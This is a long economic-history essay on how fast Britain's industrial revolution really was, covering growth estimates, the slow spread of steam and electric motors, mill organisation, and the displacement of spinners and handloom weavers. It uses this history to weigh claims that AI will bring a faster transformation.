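# The pace of the industrial revolution and what a compressed version would change

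## The claim about pace and how speed is measured

The industrial revolution was the shift from hand production and farming to machines, fossil fuel and factories. It began in Britain, where historians usually place it between about 1760 and 1850, and reached other countries later. As Wrigley explained in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003), people before then took almost every material they used from plants and animals, so the productivity of the land limited what an economy could make, and population growth brought economies closer to that limit. Coal, and engines that turned its heat into motion, raised the limit. By 1851, Britain had the most productive economy in the world, and in several key industries it made as much as all other countries combined.

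People who write about new technology often argue that the industrial revolution was slow enough to give people and institutions time to adapt, and that a change of the same size within years or weeks would not be. This argument combines a claim about growth, an explanation and a forecast, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. Britain may have changed quickly in the places that mattered, or it may have changed slowly and still adapted badly. A later society may also adapt faster than Britain could.

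### Polanyi's comparison of two rates

The economic historian Karl Polanyi gave the argument its classic form in *The Great Transformation* (1944). His main example, enclosure, predates the factories. From the late fifteenth century, English landlords hedged in open fields and common land and turned much of it from crops to sheep pasture. Smallholders lost their homes and their work. Polanyi did not dispute that enclosure could double or treble the value of land, or that the wool supplied a cloth trade that employed some of the people who had been displaced. But he worried about whether the dispossessed could find new livings before the loss of the old ones ruined them. That depended, he wrote, on "the relative rates of change and adjustment".

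Polanyi argued that the Crown gave people affected by enclosure more time. From the 1490s to the 1640s, Tudor and early Stuart governments legislated against depopulation and used the royal courts against enclosers. Later historians dismissed the effort as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that they had mistaken its purpose, and that its achievement was to slow enclosure even though it didn't stop it.

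That reply is logical, but Polanyi offers little evidence for it. He doesn't estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws, and some of what he reports suggests that they were easy to dodge and may not have slowed it much. The reformer John Hales admitted that nobody could collect evidence against the enclosers, because they had their own servants sworn on to the juries. A landlord could sometimes escape the penalty by driving a single furrow across the field.

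The mechanism does not depend on the example, though. *Polanyi Among the Postliberals*, in Law & Liberty, remarks that Polanyi "all but specifies a mathematical model", and a crude one with invented numbers shows how pace matters. Suppose that a change takes work from 100,000 people, and that the rest of the economy can find new livings for 5,000 a year. If the change takes twenty years, it displaces 5,000 people a year and nobody waits long. If it takes two years, it displaces the same total, but 90,000 people are still without a living at the end, and the last of them will wait another eighteen years. If the economy could place 50,000 people a year, however, the two-year version would leave no backlog either. So much of the dispute about compression is about whether the rate of adjustment can rise along with the rate of change.

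Polanyi thought Britain industrialized too fast. He described the industrial revolution in England as "an avalanche of social dislocation", far worse than enclosure, and it came when the Crown's protections were long gone. Citing him only for the principle that pace matters leaves out this judgment.

### The claim in 2026

On 13 July 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement. Its signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could drive an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and they call for institutions to steer the technology to complement people.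 More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates and, as Fortune (2026) reported, the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later the count was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

The statement compares only size and speed. Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at Anthropic, linked this to adaptation in the organisers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). "Steam, electricity, and computers each gave societies decades to adapt," he said, whereas AI might give only a few years. This argument assumes that societies used those decades to adapt.

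Paul Krugman and Tyler Cowen, who agree on little in politics, both signed. Their signatures are good evidence that the worry is widespread among economists, but not of what happened in Britain after 1760. The signatories do not define "larger" or "shorter". As The Decoder pointed out in *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn...*, they also hedge throughout with "may" and "could".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did not sign, but in April 2026 he had put numbers on the comparison, saying that the arrival of artificial general intelligence would be equivalent to "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". Interpreting this claim requires knowing how fast the industrial revolution was, which depends on what one measures.

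### Four measures of speed

One measure of speed is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, which is how much warning workers and governments get if they notice the invention. Another is the speed of its diffusion, or spread among possible users after the first. Diffusion matters more for the displacement of workers, because a machine used in only three mills threatens few livelihoods, however ingenious it is, and it may stay in those three mills for a generation.

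Another measure is how fast total output grows, rather than what happens with individual machines. It combines every effect across the economy, including new work and cheaper goods, and gives some idea of the resources a society has to compensate the losers. A final measure is how much change falls within a single working life, say forty years. If an occupation shrinks over eighty years, it can do so through what economists call attrition, as older workers retire and young people choose other work, but if it shrinks over ten, people in their thirties have to start again.

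A technology can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another. Engineers had built steam engines long before 1830, but Crafts noted in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (2019) that the engines contributed almost nothing to national productivity growth before that date. When economic historians call the industrial revolution slow, they usually mean that output grew slowly, and it took them some time to agree even on that.

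### How fast Britain grew

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published pioneering estimates of British national output from the late seventeenth century onwards. Their figures showed growth accelerating sharply after 1785, and output per head rising by 87 per cent between 1760 and 1831. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the growth rates downwards. Wrigley calculated that, on Crafts's 1985 estimates, output per head rose by only 29 per cent over the same years.

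Antràs and Voth's *Productivity Growth during the English Industrial Revolution* (2000) describes two faults in the older figures. Deane and Cole had converted money incomes into real output with an unsuitable price index, and Walther Hoffmann, who had compiled an earlier index of industrial production, had given far too much weight to cotton. Hoffmann assumed that the industries without records had grown at the average pace of those with records, which in effect doubled cotton's weight. On Harley's figures, cotton output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, or roughly 7 per cent a year. Suppose, for illustration, that all other industries grew by 1 per cent a year. Industry as a whole would then grow by about 1.4 per cent a year if cotton made up 6 per cent of it, and by about 1.7 per cent if cotton made up 12 per cent.

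Crafts and Harley both left the estimated size of the mid-nineteenth-century economy unchanged. Slower growth to the same end point has to start from a higher level, so Crafts's rates imply that British output in 1760 was about 60 per cent larger than Deane and Cole had supposed. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours must therefore have opened up before it had more than a few factories.

Estimates of total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that more labour, capital or land does not explain, fell even further. Charles Feinstein, using Deane and Cole's output figures, had put this at 1.3 per cent a year for 1801 to 1831. Crafts lowered the estimate to 0.7 per cent in 1985, and Crafts and Harley lowered it to 0.35 per cent in 1992.

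Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the result using incomes instead of output. If an economy produces more from the same inputs, somebody must receive the proceeds, so productivity growth should equal the growth of real wages, rents and returns on capital, each weighted by its share of national income. From data on prices, wages, rents and capital costs, they found that productivity growth was close to zero between 1770 and 1800 and accelerated after 1800, much as Crafts and Harley had found. The sources are largely independent, which makes this a valuable check on the data, though not on the theory. Both methods assume perfect competition and constant returns to scale, and both go wrong by the same amount where those assumptions fail.

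The fullest output series now comes from a 2015 book by Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues. They reconstructed English and then British output from 1270 to 1870, sector by sector, using manorial accounts, probate inventories, farm accounts and trade records. Crafts judges that their figures broadly confirm the Crafts-Harley picture. The figures show slightly slower growth still in the first three decades of the nineteenth century. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) puts growth in income per head in Great Britain at 0.48 per cent a year from 1700 to 1870.

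Doubling times make rates this small easier to picture. A quantity that grows by *g* per cent a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*/100) years, or roughly 70/*g* when *g* is small. At 0.48 per cent, doubling takes about 145 years, so a child born in 1700 would have had to live until 1845 to see average income double. The growth rates below are from Broadberry, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

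| Period | Income per head, % a year | Doubling time, years | Total output, % a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 365 | 0.49 | 142 |
| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 158 | 1.21 | 58 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 94 | 2.08 | 34 |
| 1700–1870 | 0.48 | 145 | 1.31 | 53 |
| 1950–1973 (United Kingdom) | 2.4 | 29 | 2.9 | 24 |

In the early nineteenth century, total output doubled in about a generation, but income per head took almost three times as long to double because population was growing by 1.34 per cent a year. This growth in income per head was not unusually fast by England's standards. Income per head had grown by 0.82 per cent a year between the 1650s and 1700, while the population shrank slightly. In the industrial revolution, income per head and population rose together, and Broadberry puts most weight on the fact that income per head seldom fell, and then only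 mildly.

Hassabis's phrase can be read in two ways. If it means ten times the British rate, income per head grows by 4.8 per cent a year and doubles in about fifteen years. That would be twice as fast as in Britain's best postwar decades, but people have lived through change on that scale. If it means ten times the amount of change in a tenth of the time, the rate is a hundred times Britain's, or roughly 50 per cent a year, and income doubles in less than two years. Hassabis was presumably not making a growth forecast.

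Other recent work agrees that the pace was slow and disagrees about when it began. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid output estimates and infer productivity from wages and population. Their starting point is that, with a fixed amount of land, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises. In logarithms,

wage = constant + productivity − α × population,

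where α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. The Black Death of 1348 cut the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy, so the response of wages to it gives one estimate of α. With α in hand, any rise in wages that population cannot account for counts as productivity growth. In 1630 England had almost exactly the wages and the population it had had in 1300, which means that productivity had not moved in more than three centuries.

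Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to about 1600 and estimate a rate of 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. At the later rate, productivity doubles in about 140 years. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land in production. The exact dates are somewhat uncertain, because another draft of their paper, *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimates 3 per cent a decade, rising to 6 per cent from 1770, which puts the acceleration forty years earlier. Broadberry's series shows income per head rising slowly from the Middle Ages. None of these estimates supports the sudden take-off described in older textbooks.

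Britain industrialized more slowly than the countries that followed it. Crafts estimated that continental countries later achieved the same rise in income in about a third of the time.

### What a national average leaves out

Some historians concluded from such figures that the term "industrial revolution" had become a nuisance because it suggested a break as abrupt as the French Revolution. Mokyr's *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution* reports this complaint but keeps the term as a useful abstraction. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson defended the term more forcefully in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990) and in the version they published two years later. They argued that historians who had turned away from the idea of a unique turning point had relied on the wrong evidence. Regions specialised, masters reorganised work, and employers used the labour of women and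 children in new ways. Much of this change was rapid, but a national growth rate captures little of it.

Berg and Hudson also distrusted the growth rate. Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, although transport, finance and the law were visibly changing. The index omitted several trades that had made real advances, including glass and pottery. Small firms left few records, and counting yards or tons does not measure improvements in quality. Berg and Hudson thought that all these errors made the estimate of growth too low.

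In 1997 Peter Temin used Britain's trade to argue that productivity had risen in more industries than cotton and iron. Britain exported a wide range of manufactures, from pottery to soap. He reasoned that if only cotton and iron had become more productive, Britain should have exported those two and imported its other manufactures.

Crafts and Harley accepted that British growth between 1750 and 1850 was "historically unique and internationally remarkable", and that industrial change had altered the structure of society. But they denied that national growth had leapt within one generation. Their main reason was that the modern sector was small. Even in the 1840s, cotton, iron and steam together accounted for less than a quarter of British manufacturing, so a revolution there could barely raise total growth. They replied to Temin with a model of the whole economy. In that model, a country with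 a fast-growing population and limited farmland has to import food and pay for it with manufactures, including some from industries that have not improved much.

The gradualists have the better case on national output. Output series, factor payments, and wages set against population all point to slow growth, and the rival indices either differ little from the gradualists' or, like Javier Cuenca Esteban's higher figures for cotton, have convinced few specialists. But Berg and Hudson's objection matters more for the question of adaptation, because people lose a particular trade in a particular town. Wrigley points out that England had about 8 per cent of Europe's population in the second half of the eighteenth century but about 70 per cent of its urban growth. The people who moved into those towns lived through faster change than the figure of 0.44 per cent a year suggests.

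The amount of change within a working life varied widely. On Broadberry's figures, agriculture's share of the British labour force fell from 31.7 to 23.5 per cent between 1801 and 1841, while industry's rose from 36.4 to 45.6 per cent, a gain of about one job in eleven. Yet the number of farm workers kept rising, by 0.64 per cent a year in the first half of the century, so agriculture as a whole did not have to shed workers. Instead, a smaller share of each new generation went into farming. In cotton, output multiplied 23 times between 1770 and 1815, within the span of a single long career.

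## Steam engines and electric motors: why new machines took decades to raise output

National output grew slowly while cotton boomed partly because the steam engine, the best-known machine of the period, contributed very little until late. Economists class steam with electricity and computing as general purpose technologies, which start out crude, improve over a long period and are eventually used across most of the economy. Steam and electricity both took decades to raise national productivity. Better engineering could have shortened that delay if the machines themselves caused it, but would not have been enough on its own if people needed the time to work out how to use them.

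### From Newcomen to high pressure

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Every stroke cooled the cylinder, so the engine burned a lot of coal to reheat it. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the main cylinder hot. Later engineers used steam at much higher pressure, which did more work for the same fuel, but most British factories did not adopt high pressure until after 1850.

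Crafts (2003) traced this spread in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, using horsepower figures from J. W. Kanefsky's doctoral thesis. The last column of the table gives the yearly cost of one steam horsepower, including coal, labour, interest and depreciation, in a textile mill close to cheap coal. The 1760 cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the bottom row's cost is for 1910.

| Year | Steam, horsepower | Water, horsepower | Wind, horsepower | Steam's share, % | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower, £ |
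|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 10,000 | 6 | 33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 15,000 | 21 | 20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 47 | 20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 5,000 | 98 | 4.0 |

Three decades after Watt's patent, water wheels still supplied more than three times as much power as steam engines. Steam matched water power in 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

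### What steam added to growth

Economists estimate a technology's contribution to growth by a method called growth accounting. They start from a simple description of the economy, in which output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L* and a productivity term *A*:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Under perfect competition, α equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The growth of output per worker then has two parts:

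growth of Y/L = α × growth of K/L + growth of A

The first part comes from giving each worker more equipment. The remainder is total factor productivity growth.

Crafts borrowed a refinement that Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had devised for computers. They separated the new kind of capital from all other capital, gave it its own share of income, and counted the productivity gains in supplying it separately. For steam engines in mills and mines, this becomes:

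steam's contribution = engines' share of national income × growth of horsepower per worker + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a percentage of GDP

Between 1870 and 1910, income from steam engines made up 2.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. On 9.659 million horsepower, that saved about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP, which is 0.05 points a year over forty years. Together, the two effects added 0.14 points a year to growth.

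Steam horsepower per worker had grown at the same 3.9 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. But engines then earned only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the extra horsepower added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Crafts counted no further gain from cheaper steam power because steam power had hardly become cheaper. He calculated the contribution of railways, which depended entirely on steam, in the same way and added it to the total.

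| Period | Engines in mills and mines, points a year | Railways, points a year | Total from steam, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in the thirty years to 1830, raising it by about 0.6 per cent in total. In the twenty years to 1870 it added 0.38 points a year, for a total of nearly 8 per cent. An older calculation by G. N. von Tunzelmann, cited in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002), also suggests that the early effect was small. He estimated that without Watt's improved engine, Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower.

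Most of steam's contribution between 1830 and 1870 came from railways, which spread much faster than mill engines had. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s companies had built the main routes and about 7,000 miles of track.

Later figures in Crafts (2014), *Industrialization*, are somewhat higher, at 0.41 points for 1850–1870 and 0.31 for 1870–1910. The peak is still 1850–1870, nearly a century after Watt's patent.

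Computing raised output per worker more than steam did, and sooner. In the United States, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. The comparison is slightly unfair to steam, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points to computing's figure. Even without it, computing contributed more between 1974 and 1990, its supposedly disappointing years, than steam did at its peak.

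Growth accounting includes the cheaper power that steam provided but leaves out any other effect it had on productivity in the firms that used it. These other effects were probably small before 1850. Railways did little to change where industry was located, because canals had already made cities like Manchester and Birmingham possible. After 1850, steadier engines may have helped factories grow larger, and steamships made it easier for countries to specialise. Counting these effects would increase steam's estimated contribution and place more of it after 1850.

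The method also can't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because owners would have invested some of the same money in something else. It doesn't settle Wrigley's point about the limits of an economy that runs on plants and animals either. British mills could still turn to water power in 1830, but it's hard to see where they would have found the nine million horsepower that steam supplied in 1907.

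### Why steam spread slowly

Early steam engines burned so much coal that they made sense only where it was cheap. A Newcomen engine needed about 30 lb for each horsepower-hour, Watt's engine 12.5 lb, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5 lb, and the engines of the early twentieth century 2 lb. (Crafts gives these amounts per year, which must be a mistake.) In the early eighteenth century, coal in western Britain cost about a tenth as much as in Antwerp, according to price data that Crafts took from Robert Allen.

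Cheap coal made wasteful engines affordable but weakened the incentive to improve them. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines in Cornwall, where the tin mines paid high prices for coal. High-pressure engines weren't worth their cost in textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

Steam power was also slow to become cheaper than water power. A steam engine cost £42 per horsepower to install in 1760 and £60 in 1830, and Crafts found that even in textiles, water power stayed cheaper for most of the industry until the 1830s. In most places in America, steam did not become cheaper for manufacturers until the 1850s. Meanwhile, British water power more than doubled between 1760 and 1830.

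The steam engine improved in many small steps, and for long stretches it barely improved. Between 1800 and about 1840, it made little progress outside Cornwall. Engineers had no good theory of why high pressure saved fuel until physicists worked one out around 1850. Engineers then put much more effort into using high pressure, and the maximum pressure in textile mills rose from 60 lb per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. Britain also had few people to do this work. In the early nineteenth century, about one worker in ten thousand was a civil engineer.

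Even when steam engines worked well, few industries used them much. In 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used practically none. Textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 per cent of British workers in 1851, fewer than domestic service and distribution.

Owners also kept equipment they had already paid for. In Lancashire, many first bought steam engines to supplement their water wheels and replaced the wheels later. When high-pressure steam became practical, many converted their existing engines. Water power still supplied more horsepower in 1907 than in 1830.

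The technical obstacles to steam were high fuel consumption, weak boilers and the lack of a theory. The economic ones were coal prices, competition from water power and the value of existing equipment. The narrow range of trades using steam was partly a technical obstacle and partly an economic one. Organisation was barely an obstacle because, as Devine (1983) noted in *From Shafts to Wires*, a factory that switched from water to steam changed its source of power without having to change much else.

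### Learning how to run a cotton mill

Steam's slow progress did little to delay the displacement of hand spinners, because the machines that replaced them ran mostly on water. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for forms of power other than steam. Between 1785 and 1800 the real price of the finest cotton yarn fell by 93 per cent, while Britain's steam engines totalled no more than 35,000 horsepower.

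Spinning machines, however, required a new organisation of work. Women had spun cotton at home, on simple wheels, for merchants who supplied the raw material. The machines needed a common source of power and closer supervision, so owners had to move the work into mills, and nobody knew much about how to design or run one. The building had to carry power to every floor, withstand the vibration, let in daylight and pass cotton from one machine to the next without a pause. Managers also had to find a new way to pay people. A piece rate makes sense for a woman spinning alone at home, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, and it was hard to tell how much each worker had contributed.

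Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, measured how long this learning took in France. They used a government survey of 340 mechanised cotton mills in 1806 and a census of 528 in the 1840s. They compared these with similar records on ironworks and paper mills. Those industries also adopted new technology from Britain, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit it into their existing arrangements.

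In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker, by value, as one at the 10th percentile. By the 1840s the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average output per worker rose by 82 per cent, on a logarithmic measure, mostly because very unproductive mills disappeared. Productivity grew by 3.9 per cent a year at the 10th percentile and 1.0 per cent at the 90th. In ironworks and paper mills, by contrast, productive and unproductive plants improved at roughly the same rate.

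Few of the less productive cotton mills improved. Instead, new mills with better methods took their place. Only 5 per cent of the cotton mills of 1806 survived to the 1840s, compared with 38 per cent of the ironworks. In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were already 58 per cent more productive than the others. If the main problem had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been more productive. The productivity gap remained when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine and the number of spindles per worker.

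Floor plans of 59 mills support the same explanation. Those built before 1820 had up to seven storeys and ranged in shape from long and thin to square. Later builders settled on about three storeys and a floor twice as long as it was wide. Mills near a highly productive competitor also did better in 1806. This advantage had mostly gone by the 1840s, as one would expect if owners had been copying their neighbours and everybody had caught up by then.

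Some of this evidence is thin. The surviving floor plans probably come from larger and better-known mills, and Juhász and colleagues don't claim that the correlation with distance is causal. They also had to estimate each mill's revenue in 1806 from its output and a list of official prices. But the contrast with iron and paper is hard to explain by better machinery alone. It suggests that once the industry knew how to build the machines, it still took about a generation to learn how to organise mills around them. Much of that learning happened as badly designed mills closed and new ones were built.

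### One motor for each machine

American factories faced a similar problem with electricity. Until late in the nineteenth century, a typical factory had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

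The first electric motor to drive factory machinery probably began running in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing. According to Devine, their share rose to 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

At first, most owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 departments. In the final arrangement, unit drive, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

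Salesmen first promoted electric drive as a way to save coal. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent. The main benefit was freedom of layout. Once the shafts had gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from early adopters who were pleased with electric drive, so the average factory may have gained less.

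Some of the delay was technical. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and simpler, reached the market in the early 1890s, but they ran at a fixed speed, and many machines needed several speeds. Toolmakers still built most machines to be driven by belts, and in 1904 an engineer complained that the machines needed "a complete re-design".

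Cost also held back electric drive. In the early 1890s, a large factory could run its machines more cheaply on steam. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity became cheap and widely available only as power companies grew. Even then, few manufacturers wanted to scrap working equipment, so new factories switched first. One shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

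The organisational delay arose because manufacturers first saw the electric motor as a substitute for the steam engine, and recognised only with experience that it allowed a different kind of factory. Each stage of this change depended on technical and economic changes, so the three kinds of delay overlapped. For example, a manager in 1895 who had imagined the ideal electric factory would have struggled to buy the machines for it.

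### The dynamo and the computer

In the 1980s, as Robert Solow put it, economists could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) compared this puzzle with the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current, and made electrification a famous precedent for computing. Excitement about electricity began in the 1880s, but David argued that the large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s, when manufacturers redesigned their factories.

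Devine compiled manufacturing statistics that fit this account well. Output per hour of work rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919 and by 72 per cent between 1919 and 1929. Electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power in 1919, so a shortage of motors alone can't explain the slower growth before then. Factories must have begun using motors differently, or something else must have changed in the 1920s.

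It's less clear that unit drive was the main change. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on drive systems, so Devine had to date the spread of unit drive from engineering debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought individual motors predominated among newly installed equipment, which suggests that many older machines still ran in groups. Unit drive therefore can't easily explain so large a rise in output across all of manufacturing by 1929.

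Crafts estimated that electricity contributed 0.54 of the 2.15 percentage points by which American output per worker grew each year between 1899 and 1929. This is a lot for one technology, and more than steam ever contributed, but three-quarters of the growth came from other sources. The estimate is not an independent check on David, because nearly half of electricity's contribution consists of gains from reorganisation, and Crafts based that figure on work by David and Gavin Wright.

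Crafts also offered a simpler answer to Solow's puzzle. Computers made up a small part of the capital stock in the 1980s, as steam engines had before 1830, so even a rapid increase in their number could not have raised national productivity much. On this view, economists had expected too much, and slow reorganisation isn't needed to explain the puzzle. The two explanations are compatible, and which matters more probably depends on the date. A technology's small share of the economy explains the early years well, but it doesn't explain American factories in 1919. David (1989) conceded that his analogy would have many limitations if readers took it very literally.

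Crafts compared steam, electricity and computing and concluded that the wait for a sizeable productivity gain had shortened over time. He estimated the wait at about 80 years for steam, counting from Watt's engine, and, following David, about 40 years for electricity, counting from the first commercial power stations. But three technologies are not many for a trend, and the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting from Newcomen's engine instead of Watt's makes the wait for steam nearly 140 years.

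## Spinners and weavers in Britain: what displaced workers went through, 1770–1860

Hand spinning and then handloom weaving disappeared from Britain over several decades, while national income per head grew by less than 1 per cent a year. If a slow pace of change protects workers, it should have protected the spinners and weavers.

### The end of hand spinning

Around 1770, women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn on wheels at home, mostly for piece rates. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population. Craig Muldrew had suggested 10 per cent for England. Schneider's working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* estimated that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of women and children. Spinning was probably the largest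 source of work outside farming, and it mattered most in the months when farms had no work for women.

Machines then greatly reduced the labour needed for spinning. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 lb of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the eighteenth century. Samuel Crompton's mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, needed 2,000 hours in 1780, and later versions needed 1,000 around 1790 and 300 around 1795. No hand spinner could have competed by accepting lower pay. Wool and flax were harder to mechanise, so hand spinning lasted longer in some districts than in others. When Frederick Eden surveyed the poor in 1797, he still found only a handful of places where women had little or only seasonal work.

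Nobody collected unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared descriptions of women's work in particular places. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and reported spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 the commissioners investigating poor relief published replies from 1,563 parishes. In 34 per cent of them, women had little or irregular work, and in 14 per cent they had none. Of the places Schneider found in both sources, more than 40 per cent had spinning around 1770, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By the 1830s none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

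This comparison can't isolate the effect of the machines. The population had grown quickly and enclosure had removed other sources of income, so some of these women would have been short of work anyway. But a number of parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it, and the factories didn't replace the lost work. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the factory jobs that the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider concludes that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find other work.

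The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond thought workers stopped attacking spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because growing trade had soon absorbed the displaced spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept this. It may be right for Lancashire, where many former spinners took up weaving, but it can't be right for the whole country. The number of cotton weavers grew by only about 200,000 between 1780 and 1820, many of them were men, and a spinner in a Suffolk village could not easily move to a loom near Manchester.

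Nobody has measured how much income these households lost. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, describes farm labourers' families who could no longer afford white bread, beef and beer without the wife's earnings, and ate potatoes and porridge instead. Allen blames the spinning machines for this, though commentators blamed the labourers for having too many children. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett found a Gloucestershire village in decay, partly because the blanket makers of Witney no longer sent wool there for spinning.

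The parish replies of 1834 make it hard to believe that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, as some scholars have argued. Humphries and Schneider's *Stranded spinsters* argues that historians neglected the spinners partly because almost all of them were women and children working at home with simple equipment. Writers on automation usually cite the handloom weavers instead, although there were far fewer of them.

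### The good years of the handloom weavers

Cheap machine-made yarn created a lot of work for weavers. A merchant, known as a manufacturer, supplied the yarn and paid a piece rate for the finished cloth, which the weaver made at home. The trade was easy to learn, and a loom was cheap to buy or rent. In 1770 a cotton weaver earned about 75 pence a week, well below a building labourer's wage. Weekly earnings peaked at 276 pence (£1 3s.) in 1805.

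The figures for looms and weavers below are from Allen. The earnings are from a series that George Wood compiled in 1910.

| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Handloom weavers' weekly earnings, pence | Share of cotton cloth woven by power, % | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | – | – | – |
| 1792 | 95,000 | – | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 0 | hundreds |
| 1812 | 208,000 | – | 1 | 2,400 |
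| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 10 | 14,150 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 75 (in 1830) | 55 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | – | 71 | 108,894 |
| 1845 | 60,000 | – | 95 | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | – | 97 | 249,627 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | – | 100 | 400,000 |

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew little about machinery, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without making it profitable. In 1802 William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first profitable one. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But a mill could run for twelve to fourteen hours a day and employ women, who cost less than handloom weavers. After 1803 a machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver with an assistant run two looms.

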